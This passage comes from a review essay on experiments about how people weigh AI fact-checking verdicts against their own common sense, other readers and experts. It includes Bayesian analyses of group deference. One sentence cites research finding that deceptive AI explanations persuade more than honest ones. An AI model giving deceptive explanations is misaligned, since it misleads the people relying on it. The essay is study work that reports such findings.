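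The word "initial" is also ambiguous. Study 2 recorded no judgment before participants read the first explanation, so an "initial inclination" may have come from that explanation. A participant who leaned towards "true" after reading that a claim's wording was factual, and then resisted the second explanation, could describe this in the same words as someone who had believed the claim for months.

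Study 1 did record a judgment beforehand, and Gong and colleagues used it to look for confirmation bias. They reasoned that a conflicting pair of explanations gives everyone something to agree with. If people favor the explanation they like, those who see a conflicting pair should change their answers less often than the other groups and grow more confident in the answers they keep. In fact, most participants in every group kept their answers, and the rates of change did not differ significantly. Confidence in kept answers rose only slightly among people who saw conflicting explanations, and it rose more among people whose explanations agreed. The team concluded that there was no strong evidence that conflicting explanations increased confirmation bias.

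This test compares the groups with one another, so it would miss a bias they all shared. To raise its accuracy from about 58% to 85%, the group with agreeing explanations had to correct at least 27 answers in 100, unless it started with easier claims. If the group with conflicting explanations changed answers about as often and gained almost nothing, its members must have abandoned right answers nearly as often as they corrected wrong ones.

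### Which sources people say they used

Readers can resolve a conflict between explanations by reading the evidence. Warren and colleagues made that easy in the experiment described earlier by placing two evidence documents beside each AI verdict. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims, and the AI was wrong on half of them. A third saw explanations that justified the verdict, a third saw explanations of the certainty figure, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the figure.

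Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, rather than saying whether a claim was true. They had five minutes for each claim. Warren and colleagues chose this design after a trial in which people with unlimited time tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI.

People used the AI's prediction in 73.4% of cases when it was correct and in 35.7% when it was incorrect. So they could often tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, but still relied on about a third of the incorrect ones. Under-reliance is harder to judge, because in the 26.6% of cases where they didn't use a correct prediction, they asked for more research, which doesn't necessarily mean they thought the AI was wrong. They used predictions with high certainty more often than those with low certainty (62.6% vs. 46.5%), while the type of explanation made no significant difference.

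After each decision, participants ticked the sources they had based it on. They could tick several.

| Source | All participants | Verdict explanation | Certainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence documents | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| AI explanation | 51.8% | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
| AI verdict | 41.1% | 45.8% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| AI certainty | 31.0% | 31.0% | 27.1% | 34.8% |
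| Own knowledge | 20.3% | 15.8% | 19.6% | 25.5% |

The software's records support the top row. Of all participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Among those who got no explanation from the AI, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. They also reported using their own knowledge most. People who get no reasons from the AI seem to compensate by relying more on the documents and what they already know, though the differences in reported use of knowledge are modest.

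The 20.3% figure for own knowledge is probably too low for everyday use. The instructions told participants to approach each claim as new, even if they had seen it before, and to consider only the information on the screen. Warren and colleagues also replaced claims that people in the trial found too familiar. As a result, participants had never come across the claim in 58% of cases and were confident that they knew the answer in only 2.5%. Participants who knew something about a claim relied more on their own knowledge. On X, people choose which posts to ask about and are not told to set aside what they know.

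The list of sources also had no option for common sense. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Spotting such an error takes the reader's own general reasoning, but a person who did so might well tick "AI explanation".

Warren and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the system, and compared the answers with what they had used. Participants who trusted it more used the AI's explanations somewhat more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence somewhat less (−0.29). Correlations run from −1, where one measure always falls as the other rises, to +1, where they always rise together. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

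The figures for trust and use of the AI's predictions are inconsistent. Across all participants the correlation is +0.425, but within the three groups it is −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. Such a reversal can happen when groups differ greatly in both measures, but these groups hardly differed. Average trust ran from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and use of predictions from 51.8% to 57.8%. At least one set of figures must be wrong. The three group figures average −0.29, which is exactly the overall correlation between trust and use of evidence, so they may be the evidence figures printed in the wrong place. Until someone corrects the numbers, this experiment cannot be cited as evidence that people who trust an AI follow it more.

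### Thinking aloud with an AI checker

People who tick boxes after a decision may already have forgotten how they reached it. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) had 22 volunteers talk while they worked. The volunteers read an article about the film industry and checked its claims against a table of 1,724 films. The researchers wrote the article and planted six claims in it: three that the data supported, two that were misleading and one that the data could not settle. A panel beside the article offered four tools. Auto Check gave an AI verdict with reasons and a chart, and AI Chat answered questions. The other two let people search the table or draw their own charts without AI.

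Nine people got the AI's answer first and then confirmed it by hand, which was the most common approach. Six worked by hand first and used AI as a supplement, and four did both side by side. Many switched approaches from one claim to the next. People opened the chart tool 55 times after Auto Check had finished, to see whether the data supported the verdict.

Ten of the 22 participants took agreement between tools as a sign that they could stop checking. One was mostly sure of an answer when both AI tools gave it, and completely sure after also plotting the data by hand. This participant was right to gain confidence from the chart but gave the second AI tool's answer too much weight. The two tools, Auto Check and AI Chat, both ran on GPT-4.1 and read the same data, so they were likely to share mistakes, and the second answer was much weaker evidence than an independent one would have been.

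Disagreement between the two AI tools had the opposite effect. Inconsistent numbers damaged trust even when both tools had reached the same conclusion. One participant, who got a different correlation from each tool, asked, "why are the numbers not consistent?"

One participant relied on Auto Check at first, caught it in a wrong verdict, and did not use it again for the rest of the session. Abandoning the tool is defensible when a reader has so little evidence about its accuracy. The reader in the theory section, for example, thinks a checker is equally likely to be 95% accurate or no better than a coin flip. A single error that this reader is certain of cuts the chance that the checker is the accurate kind from 50% to 9%.

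Auto Check was in fact neither of those things. For 79 verdicts, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues could compare its answer and the participant's with their own:

| Researchers' answer | Auto Check agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Data cannot settle it | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All | 71% | 76% |

Auto Check approved nearly all the sound claims but also most of the misleading ones, so its approval was weak evidence (a likelihood ratio of about 1.7), while a verdict of "misleading" was strong evidence. These rates come from repeated checks of just six claims, so they are a better guide to the tool's performance on this article than to its performance in general. A participant who stopped using Auto Check after one error lost its useful warnings as well as its nearly worthless approvals. It would have been better to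 keep using the tool and trust its warnings more than its approvals, but nobody could have learned to do that from a half-hour session.

Most mistakes, by people and by the AI, concerned one sentence. It cited the correct statistic that dramas have the highest average rating on the film site IMDb as evidence that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. Anyone who checked the statistic found it was right. Participants' average confidence in their verdicts across all claims was 6.35 out of 7.

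These volunteers came from university networks, used AI almost daily, knew how to read charts and had a data set that contained most of the answers. Few people who ask a chatbot about a rumour have such data. The recordings show that participants checked the AI's verdicts, but not whether they checked unwelcome ones more closely, because the researchers did not ask what they believed beforehand. Most readers also have little reason to prefer one answer when an article is about film ratings.

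### What readers mean by common sense

People often say they judge by common sense when there is no data set to consult. Mohamed, Salsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of cancer patients and caregivers to online cancer misinformation*, interviewed 19 patients and six caregivers at a hospital in Dammam, Saudi Arabia. One patient checked information against experience and common sense, saying that "if the information is realistic, then I trust it". Participants in *E-health literacy levels of multiple sclerosis patients in Lebanon* similarly said they relied on their "logic", which they felt they had acquired through years of experience, though none was completely confident in it.

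Those interviews were about health information on the web in general, but people speak of chatbots in much the same way. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) observed people using web search and a chatbot. One participant accepted an answer, saying, "That actually sounds logical, so with that, it's basically already answered."

The phrase "common sense" covers several kinds of judgment. Someone who has lived with multiple sclerosis for ten years and finds a miracle cure unrealistic is using knowledge of the disease, which counts here as prior knowledge. Someone who has never heard of the disease but doubts all miracle cures is using common sense in the narrower meaning. The participant who found an answer "logical" was judging whether it was coherent, and false answers can be coherent too.

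In an earlier study by Warren and colleagues, some professional fact-checkers also described an intuitive sense, based on years of experience, that a claim was false. Fact-checkers then investigate the claim and find out whether the hunch was right. A patient who dismisses a web page as unrealistic usually never learns the answer, so years of such judgments can build confidence without improving accuracy.

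Participants' comments suggest some of the cues they use. The clearest example of judging by plausibility comes from a participant in Gong and colleagues' second study who did not know what a political claim was about, but reasoned that "bragging from a political person is usually not true". This is a reasonable way to form a prior belief when one knows nothing else. Other participants took emotional or one-sided language as a warning. Some considered who the speaker was, reasoning that a person in a responsible position would be careful.

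Numbers are another cue. Warren and colleagues had removed source names from their evidence documents, and participants tried to judge each document's reliability from its format, its language and, above all, its statistics. One participant usually sided with the AI's verdict if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen showed that any source was respectable. The sentence about dramas shows how a correct number can make a conclusion seem credible even when the conclusion does not follow from it.

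Appearance also affects trust. A caregiver in Mohamed and colleagues' study said that a website's design and visuals made its text easier to trust. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), 405 people read true and false health information laid out as a chatbot's answer, a news article or a forum post. They could generally tell true from false, but found the false information more credible as a chatbot answer or a forum post than as an article.

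It is hard to know how much people use these cues unprompted, because Gong and colleagues' participants mentioned tone and speakers just after reading an AI's remarks about both. For comparison, in *News Credibility Assessment Heuristics*, Khazova and Artemenko (2026) interviewed 42 ordinary internet users about their own ways of judging news items. They found that judgments based on the text alone often rested on subjective cues and confirmation bias, and sometimes contradicted each other.

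### Checking only what sounds wrong

People also use common sense to decide whether to check an AI's answer. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 38% of the chatbot users questioned said they always verified answers, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. One user said they were more likely to check an answer the more harm an error could do, the less they knew about the subject, and the more "illogical" the answer seemed.

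*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which users who already trusted automation scrutinised AI answers less, while those with little trust rejected correct information. A survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked chatbot users how much they agreed with the statement "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false."

Differential scrutiny means checking only the answers that seem wrong. It's a reasonable way to save time, but the person doing it doesn't see the errors they miss. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and that ten of the wrong answers and eight of the right ones sound odd. The person checks those 18 and finds ten errors. The other ten are among the 82 unchecked answers, about one in eight. Because every error the person found had sounded odd, their instinct seems to catch every error.

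Readers miss errors that sound right, like the wrong voter registration deadlines that Claude gave for a Michigan district. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, a participant who trusted the chatbot got the task wrong.

### Surprising truths and familiar falsehoods

Common sense can also lead people to doubt a true claim because it sounds unlikely. One of the true claims in Gong and colleagues' experiments was Mitt Romney's statement to the Republican convention that his investment firm, Bain Capital, had helped to start a childcare company that Michelle Obama later praised. Anyone who assumes that politicians' boasts are usually false would have doubted it.

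Whether this does any damage depends on how the reader uses the assumption. Suppose someone thinks that 30% of politicians' boasts are true, and a checker that is right 90% of the time calls this one true. If they treat the 30% as a prior belief and update it, they should be 79% sure that the claim is true. If they instead reject any verdict that conflicts with their assumption, they will stay at 30% and under-rely on a good checker.

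A false claim can also appeal to common sense. Warren and colleagues used the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate as much energy as went into building it. The claim came from a distorted quotation. The original said that a badly placed windmill may never generate that much energy, but one at a good site could do so in three years or less. The AI correctly called the claim false, but with a stated certainty of only 31%, so a reader who found the claim sensible would have had an easy excuse to ignore the verdict.

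A verdict of "false" can also seem odd to readers simply because the claim is familiar. Warren and colleagues' materials include the saying that a pessimist sees the difficulty in every opportunity and an optimist the opportunity in every difficulty, which is widely credited to Winston Churchill. Their example answer marks the attribution as false, and one of the documents shows a Cardiff clergyman, the Rev. F. W. Cole, rather than Churchill, talking about pessimists. Many readers will have seen the line credited to Churchill, so the verdict will seem odd to them.

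People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, whether or not it is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. A reader affected this way would sincerely report that the claim "sounded right" and might not remember where they had seen it.

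Some people check on purpose whether an answer is repeated. The patients in Lebanon compared several sources and relied on the answer that came up most often. In *From Searching to Coping*, an interview study of Chinese women with breast cancer, one patient searched several times and felt reassured if the results were roughly the same.

Checking a claim against several sources works if the sources are independent. Suppose a reader is 50% sure of a claim, and three websites, each right 70% of the time, all say it is true. If each site checked the claim separately, the reader should become 93% sure. If two of them copied the third, the reader has only one opinion and should be 70% sure. Similarly, a chatbot adds no independent opinion if it found the same article the reader remembers.

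Familiarity might also change how much people rely on an AI verdict. In all three of Warren and colleagues' groups, participants used the AI's prediction less often for claims they knew something about, by 1.8 to 3.9 percentage points, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment had little chance of finding an effect because so few claims were well known and participants were told to treat every claim as new.

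Common sense is more reliable for some claims than for others. In the data Lu and colleagues analysed, readers' unaided impressions of news stories were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### What people cannot report

If bias works mostly outside awareness, as Taber and Lodge argue, people cannot report it. Someone who accepted a verdict because they liked it will remember it as well argued.

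People are also poor judges of what helped them. In Gong and colleagues' first study, participants rated conflicting explanations as more useful (4.84 out of 7) than a social explanation alone (4.55) or a content explanation alone (4.39). But they were less accurate with conflicting explanations (60.6%) than with either kind alone (over 70%). Perhaps the conflict made them think harder, which felt useful but didn't bring them closer to the answer.

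Readers' confidence is no better a guide to whether an AI's label is reliable. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 124 people classify the political leaning of news articles before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. Participants became more confident whether or not the label was reliable. An explanation that makes sense to a reader may be wrong, and deceptive explanations can be more persuasive than honest ones, according to the title of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024).

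People may also overstate how often they check. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people clicked on an AI system's source links only 10 to 28% of the time, whereas 38% of the users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said they always verified answers. These figures come from different people doing different things, and people can check an answer without clicking its links. But most people know they are supposed to check, so some may say they always do when they don't.

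Finally, readers who check answers that "sound wrong" might do so because the answer surprised them or because it disappointed them. Hardly any of the studies that asked people for their reasons recorded what they believed before they saw the AI's answer, and none recorded which answer they hoped for.

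## Experiments that record belief before and after the verdict

A person's final belief may match an AI verdict without having been influenced by it, as the example of the fake aircraft picture showed. To measure the verdict's influence, researchers can ask people how likely a claim is to be true, show them the verdict, and ask again.

Researchers can also compare people who saw a verdict with a randomly chosen group who did not. This gives a sound estimate of the verdict's average effect, but an average can hide changes in opposite directions. If a "false" verdict lowers belief by 20 points in half the readers and raises it by 20 points in the rest, who distrust the AI, the average stays the same and the verdict appears to have had no effect.

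Asking people what they believe before showing them the verdict also has drawbacks. Some may stick to their first answer for consistency, while others may take the repeated question as a hint to change it. People who scroll past a label on X face neither pressure.

### Ten health statements, half the verdicts wrong

In *Right, No Matter Why*, an early experiment of this kind, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) told 300 people in the United States that they were testing an AI assistant that checks health misinformation. Participants rated ten health statements from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct). After each rating, they saw the assistant's verdict and rated the statement again. The assistant was simulated, and the researchers had fixed its verdicts in advance so that half were wrong.

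One group saw only a one-sentence verdict that the statement was likely to be true or false. A second group also got a poor explanation, which was vague, supported the opposite conclusion, or was about something else, such as cats when the statement was about people. The third group got a plausible explanation. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had written arguments for both answers to each statement, and participants saw only those for the answer the researchers had chosen.

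The table averages the results over the ten statements. "Changed sides" includes people who started with no opinion and then took one.

| | Verdict only | Poor explanation | Plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the verdict | 57.5% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| Changed sides | 24.3% | 24.9% | 35.2% |
| Average movement towards the verdict | 2.7 points | 2.8 points | 4.6 points |

A verdict without an explanation was enough to shift the beliefs of more than half of the participants. Adding a poor explanation barely increased this effect and did not reduce it. In the group given the poor explanation, 42% of people complained about the quality of the advice, yet for each statement at least 40% of the group moved towards the advice.

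Sergeeva and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation matters much less than getting advice at all. This seems too strong for plausible explanations, which added 1.9 points to the 2.7 that a verdict alone produced.

Plausible explanations also misled participants the most when the verdict was wrong. On three of the five statements that got a wrong verdict, most participants were right before they saw it. Verdicts without an explanation overturned none of these majorities, those with poor explanations overturned one, and those with plausible explanations overturned all three. Three statements are too few to show how often this would happen, and a narrow majority can be overturned when only a few people change their minds.

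At the end, participants said how much they trusted the assistant. Their trust was only weakly related to how far their beliefs had moved. Averaged over the statements, the correlation was about 0.30 with bare verdicts, 0.27 with poor explanations and 0.16 with plausible ones. Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people rely on their general opinion of a system when it gives them nothing to assess, but judge a plausible explanation on its merits.

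The experiment has no group that rated the statements twice without seeing a verdict, so it cannot show how much ratings change on their own. Participants also had little reason to care whether they were right. Age, sex, education and medical knowledge did not predict whose ratings would change, though very few participants had medical expertise.

A bigger limitation is that the results pool verdicts that confirm a person's belief with verdicts that contradict it. If one person moves from 3 to 6 after reading "true" and another moves from −6 to −3 after reading the same verdict, both count as moving 3 points towards it, even though it confirmed the first person's belief and contradicted the second's. A person who starts at 10 and reads "true" counts as unmoved because 10 is the top of the scale.

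### Switching sides, growing surer and moving away

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) distinguished these cases in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. Their 304 participants rated each of 24 statements on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100%. The slider could not rest on 50%, so everyone had to lean one way. Participants then read an AI response and set the slider again, with their first answer still marked on the scale. The researchers sorted each pair of answers into one of five outcomes. The examples below assume a response that supports the statement.

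| Outcome | Example | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's side | 30% → 70% | 21.0% |
| Reinforced: already agreed, grew surer | 70% → 85% | 28.7% |
| Weakened: still disagreed, but less firmly | 30% → 40% | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | 70% → 70% | 22.1% |
| Moved against the AI | 70% → 60% | 19.3% |

The AI contradicted people's first answer about 43% of the time, so these shares mean that people switched sides after nearly half of the contradictions and softened their view after another fifth. The AI agreed with them the other 57% of the time, and they grew surer in about half of those cases. Readers do sometimes take agreement as confirmation, then, but some had started too close to the end of the slider to show any increase in confidence.

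The people who moved against the AI are harder to explain. Even a one-point move away from the AI counts, and Wu and colleagues report that moves of more than 25 points were rare. Some of this movement may come from careless use of the slider. But the published agreement rates imply that in about 5% of all answers, someone who had agreed with the AI switched to disagreeing with it after reading its response.

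People moved against the AI's position partly because they misread its response. Wu and colleagues asked participants which side the AI had taken, and 9.8% of the replies were wrong. People who had misread the response moved against the AI's actual position 75% of the time, compared with 13% for people who had read it correctly. While 19.3% of participants moved against the AI's actual position, 12.2% moved against the position they thought it had taken. People who were unsure at the start were more likely to misread the response. Participants also moved away from the AI more often when the wording was hedged, with phrases such as "might" or "I'm not sure" (22.7%, compared with 17.6% for neutral wording).

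Only half of this experiment resembles fact-checking. In 12 of the 24 trials, people responded to opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and the AI argued for or against them. The other 12 concerned facts, but the AI answered a related question instead of giving a verdict. For instance, a participant judging a claim about the 2016 Summer Olympics read an answer about where those Games took place (Rio de Janeiro) and had to work out what that meant for the claim. A "false" label is easier to interpret correctly, so 9.8% is probably too high for labels. It may be about right for chatbot answers that discuss a claim without stating a conclusion.

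The AI's factual answers were always correct, although participants did not know this. The share of factual claims that people judged correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. They therefore corrected at least 45% of their initial mistakes, but still misjudged one claim in five after seeing the correct answer. Resistance to the AI may be somewhat more common than these figures suggest. Following a rule they had set in advance, Wu and colleagues excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right, and those people may well have resisted the AI most.

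Participants moved about 25 points further when they thought the AI disagreed with them than when they thought it agreed. This does not rule out a bias towards agreeable answers, though it may appear to. Percentages exaggerate responses to contradiction even in unbiased readers, as the theory section explained, and the researchers did not ask how accurate participants thought the AI was, so the gap cannot show whether people gave contradictions their proper weight.

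### How sure the reader was

In the same experiment, people with stronger initial beliefs switched sides less often and changed their beliefs by a smaller amount. This pattern was clear for both factual claims and opinions. It suggests that AI verdicts most influence people who have barely formed a view. Unbiased readers would follow the same pattern, so it does not show that confident people were closed-minded.

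The researchers also varied how confident the AI sounded. People moved towards the AI by an average of 15.6 points with neutral wording, 13.2 with assertive wording ("undoubtedly") and 10.6 with hedged wording. Only neutral wording produced more switches than hedged wording. Perhaps an assertive tone puts off people who disagree. Responses with more sources, facts and figures were about 4 points more persuasive.

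Wu and colleagues measured how sure participants were, but did not make some of them surer than others. People who hold strong beliefs about a claim may differ from the rest in many ways, including how much they know. A better test would give some participants, chosen at random, a reliable background article and then show everyone the same verdict.

The closest study so far is *How Topic Novelty Impacts the Effectiveness of News Veracity Interventions*, which varied the topic but did not record participants' beliefs before the verdict. Participants judged articles about vaccination and climate change more accurately than articles about COVID-19 when they saw no AI rating, but less accurately when they saw one. In their written reasons, they often drew on existing beliefs or personal experience for the familiar topics, and one person recalled a mother deliberately exposing a child to mumps.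 For COVID-19, they wrote more about the article's style, evidence and source.

Novelty may not be the whole explanation. The topics also differed in how political they were and in when people answered questions about them. The researchers started collecting answers about the familiar topics in November 2019, but collected those about COVID-19 in April 2020, after the pandemic had begun.

### News judgments passed from reader to reader

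On a social network, people see other readers' reactions as well as the AI's verdict. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, recreated this with 538 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 40 short news stories about COVID-19, half of them false. For each story, a participant went through five steps:

1. Read the story.
2. Judge it real or fake, and rate their confidence from 1 to 7.
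3. See how earlier participants had judged the same story.
4. Give a final judgment, again with a confidence rating.
5. Say how likely they would be to share the story.

The researchers added each final judgment to the list that the next participant saw. They ran 480 such sequences, most with 11 people. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, participants saw an AI verdict in step 1, before they had formed a view, and in the remaining third they saw it in step 3, along with the other people's judgments. The AI was a simple text classifier that the team had tuned to judge 75% of the stories correctly. Participants knew that half the stories were false but were not told how accurate the AI was.

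Final judgments became more accurate after correct verdicts and less accurate after wrong ones. This effect stayed the same size as a story was passed along to more people. The verdicts had little effect on what people said they would share.

In their 2026 analysis of the same data, Lu and colleagues worked out how much each influence counted. They assumed that a participant's final choice follows this formula:

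log-odds of answering "real" = b₀ + b(own) × s + b(AI) × c + b(peers) × T

Here s is +1 if the participant's first impression was "real" and −1 if it was "fake", and c codes the AI's verdict in the same way. T is the number of earlier participants who answered "real" minus the number who answered "fake". b₀ allows for a general tendency to answer one way. The other three b's are the weights, which the researchers chose to make the formula fit the recorded answers as closely as possible. Their absolute size partly reflects how consistently people behave, so only their ratios can be interpreted.

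To compare the AI's verdict with the reader's own impression, the researchers could use only the sequences in which the verdict came after the impression, because seeing the verdict first may influence the impression. One AI verdict had 0.49 times as much weight as the reader's own impression (95% interval 0.33 to 0.67), and one other person's judgment had about 0.15 times as much.

If a reader's first impression is "real" and the AI says "fake", the balance, leaving b₀ aside, is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 in favour of "real", so the reader will probably keep their answer. Each additional person who answered "fake" reduces that balance by 0.15, so "fake" needs a lead of four people to tip the reader towards it.

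By the standard of Bayes' rule, participants gave the AI far too little weight. Their unaided impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time, which corresponds to 0.06 on the log-odds scale, while a verdict from a 75% accurate AI corresponds to 1.10. A reader who knew both figures would have given the AI about 18 times the weight of their own impression. This ratio is very sensitive to the accuracy of people's impressions, because its denominator is close to zero. If impressions had been right 55% of the time, the ratio would have been between 5 and 6, which is still more than ten times the relative weight that people actually gave the AI.

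But participants knew neither figure. They had no feedback until the end, so they could not tell that they were close to guessing. The low weight may also partly reflect the procedure. The "own impression" in the formula is an answer the person had typed in a moment earlier, so reluctance to change a recorded answer would produce the same low weight as trust in one's own judgment. The formula also treats every impression as equally firm, although participants had rated their confidence.

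The average of 0.49 covers people who behaved very differently. The researchers fitted a version of the formula that sorts people into types, each with its own weights, and three types described the data best. About 46% of participants clearly favoured their own view, giving the AI's verdict roughly 0.3 times as much weight. About 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, at roughly 1.8 times as much, and the remaining 34% did not fit clearly into either group. These shares are rough because each person judged only about ten stories.

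A simpler count supports the general picture. The first person in each sequence, who had no peers to consult, agreed with the AI about 65% of the time. These people would have agreed with it about half the time if they had ignored it, and 100% of the time if they had all deferred to it.

The formula leaves out the story itself, which mattered a great deal. Agreement with the AI ranged from 12% to 100% across the 40 stories. About a third of the sequences went against the AI, whether or not it was right. Lu and colleagues' theory treats each reader's impression as independent of the others', but a story that sounds plausible to one person tends to sound plausible to the next, because people share common sense, including its mistakes.

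### Does it help to judge first?

If an early verdict shapes a reader's impression, platforms might do better to show the verdict after readers have judged the claim themselves. Lu and colleagues tested this by comparing the weight of the AI's verdict with that of other people's judgments, using a version of the formula that leaves out the reader's own impression. The AI's verdict carried as much weight as about 6.1 peer judgments when shown before readers formed a first impression, and about 3.5 when shown after. They conclude that a verdict shown early anchors people's judgment more strongly.

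The separate weights suggest another reading, that most of the gap between 6.1 and 3.5 comes from people paying less attention to their peers when they had seen the AI first. In a closely related fit, moving the AI from first to later barely changed its own weight, from 0.47 to 0.42, but the weight of peers rose from 1.41 to 2.18. (The AI and peer weights are on different scales, so each can be compared only with itself across the two orders, and only if both groups answered about equally consistently.) Even the difference in peer weights falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

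That would explain why the 2022 experiment found no clear effect of timing on accuracy. When the AI was wrong, the majority in a sequence still got the story right in 32.5% of cases if the AI had come first and 37.5% if it had come later, a difference of only two sequences with 40 in each group. The figure was around 54% in sequences without an AI, so a wrong verdict that came after people had answered for themselves still did most of the harm of one that came first.

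In a second experiment in 2022, Lu and colleagues added pictures to the stories and showed some participants other people's judgments. The AI influenced these participants more than the rest, but only if its verdict came first. This may be because the verdict reached them both directly and through peers it had already influenced.

### What deference does to a group

The 2026 analysis also models how many readers judge the same claim in turn. It assumes that each reader uses Bayes' rule to combine their own impression, the AI's verdict and the earlier judgments. For example, impressions might be right 70% of the time.

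If readers believe that the AI is at least that accurate, the first reader follows its verdict whatever their own impression. The second reader knows this, learns nothing from the first reader's answer, and does the same. Every later reader also repeats the verdict, so nobody corrects the AI even when it is wrong.

If readers think the AI is better than chance but less than 70% accurate, the first reader goes by their own impression. Say the AI is right. There is a 70% chance that the first reader agrees with it, and from then on the AI and that reader together outweigh any one person's impression, so everybody follows. There is a 30% chance that the first reader disagrees. The second reader then also goes by their own impression. If that reader disagrees with the AI too, the two of them outweigh it and the group settles on the wrong answer. If the second reader agrees with the AI, the two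 readers cancel out and the third starts afresh. So the probability P that the group ends up right is given by

P = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × P

which makes P = 0.7/0.79, or about 89%. When the AI is wrong, the group can correct it only if two readers in a row reject it, or if they cancel out and later readers manage it:

P = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × P

This gives 0.49/0.79, or about 62%.

| Chance that the group ends up right (theory) | Everyone defers to the AI | Readers first use their own impressions |
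|---|---|---|
| AI right | 100% | 89% |
| AI wrong | 0% | 62% |

Whether a group does better by deferring to the AI or by using its own impressions depends on how often the AI is right. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a group that defers is right 80% of the time and a group that uses its own impressions is right 83% of the time. With a 90% accurate AI, the figures are 90% and 86%. The two groups do equally well when the AI is about 84.5% accurate. The loss from trusting a poor AI is much larger than these differences. If readers wrongly believe that a 55% accurate AI is better than they are, the group's accuracy drops from about 77% to 55%.

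The participants in the 2022 experiment were much less accurate than 70%. If 70% is replaced with 51.5%, the equations for readers who use their own impressions give 69% when the AI is right and 35% when it is wrong. In the experiment, the majority was right in 70.8% of sequences when the AI was right, and in the 32.5% and 37.5% noted earlier when it was wrong. The figures are very close, but this may be by chance. In the theory, a single reader who agrees with the AI can lead everyone who follows to agree too. Real participants gave each other far less weight, and everyone in a sequence sided with the AI in only 4.4% of cases when it came first and 11.9% when it came later.

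The theory also implies that agreement online can be weaker evidence than it seems. If ten commenters simply repeat the verdict of an AI that is right 85% of the time, an observer who started out 50% sure should end up 85% sure. If the observer mistook the comments for ten independent opinions, each right 70% of the time, they would be more than 99.9% sure.

In computer simulations, Lu and colleagues gave each reader the verdict of a separate AI. Of these readers, 60% gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much. The group's accuracy rose from 85% to 99% when the AIs were right 85% of the time, and from 77% to 88% when they were right 60% of the time. The gains depend on the AIs making independent mistakes. Chatbots that search the same web and find the same news report will often be wrong about the same claims, so the benefit in practice would be smaller.

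The simulations also added an expert whenever a group was slow to agree, since slow agreement is a sign that the AI may be wrong. This helped less because readers who trusted the AI too much often settled the question at once. With the 85% accurate AI, the simulated expert stepped in for only 13% of sequences.

### Peers and experts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, tested how people weigh an AI verdict against an expert's opinion. In three experiments, participants judged health headlines, most of which people working alone got right 50 to 60% of the time. They saw the judgments of three, five or seven earlier participants beside each headline, along with one from an expert, marked with a graduation cap. Some participants also saw an AI verdict. The researchers had invented the expert judgments so that only half agreed with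 the AI.

Because participants answered once, after seeing everything, the experiments can show the average influence of each source, but not who changed their mind or whether the verdict confirmed what they already thought.

The AI had more influence than the expert. In the first experiment, where the AI was always right and the experts had supposedly vouched for their own expertise, seeing the AI's verdict doubled the odds of a correct answer. A correct expert judgment, compared with an incorrect one, raised the odds by a factor of 1.3. In the second experiment, participants believed that the researchers had checked the experts' degrees. The expert's factor rose to 1.8, while the AI's was 2.2.

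If anything, this comparison understates the AI's effect, because it compares a right expert with a wrong one but a right AI with no AI. The third experiment allows a more even comparison, because its AIs were right only 80% or 55% of the time. The odds of a correct answer were about 5 times as high when the AI was right as when it was wrong, and about 1.4 times as high when the expert was right as when the expert was wrong. Part of the AI's larger effect may come from the headlines, since those that mislead an AI may also be harder for people to judge. Overall, the 80% accurate AI improved people's judgments slightly, and the 55% accurate one did not improve them.

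In the first two experiments, the AI's verdict helped most when the expert disagreed with it. A simple explanation is that there were more errors to correct in those cases. The AI was always right in those experiments, so an expert who disagreed was always wrong and had led people without the AI into more mistakes. This explanation is simpler than supposing that people side with the AI in a dispute.

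Other participants' judgments also influenced people, and part of the AI's effect was indirect, because it swayed earlier readers whose answers then swayed later ones. People seem to have partly allowed for this. In all three experiments, a correct majority among the peers had less influence when the AI agreed with it, keeping between 63% and 76% of its usual weight on the log-odds scale. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants realised their peers might have been following the AI. If so, they were right to give their peers' judgments less weight, but ignoring them altogether would have been a mistake because many readers did not simply copy the AI.

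## Experiments on claims that touch political beliefs

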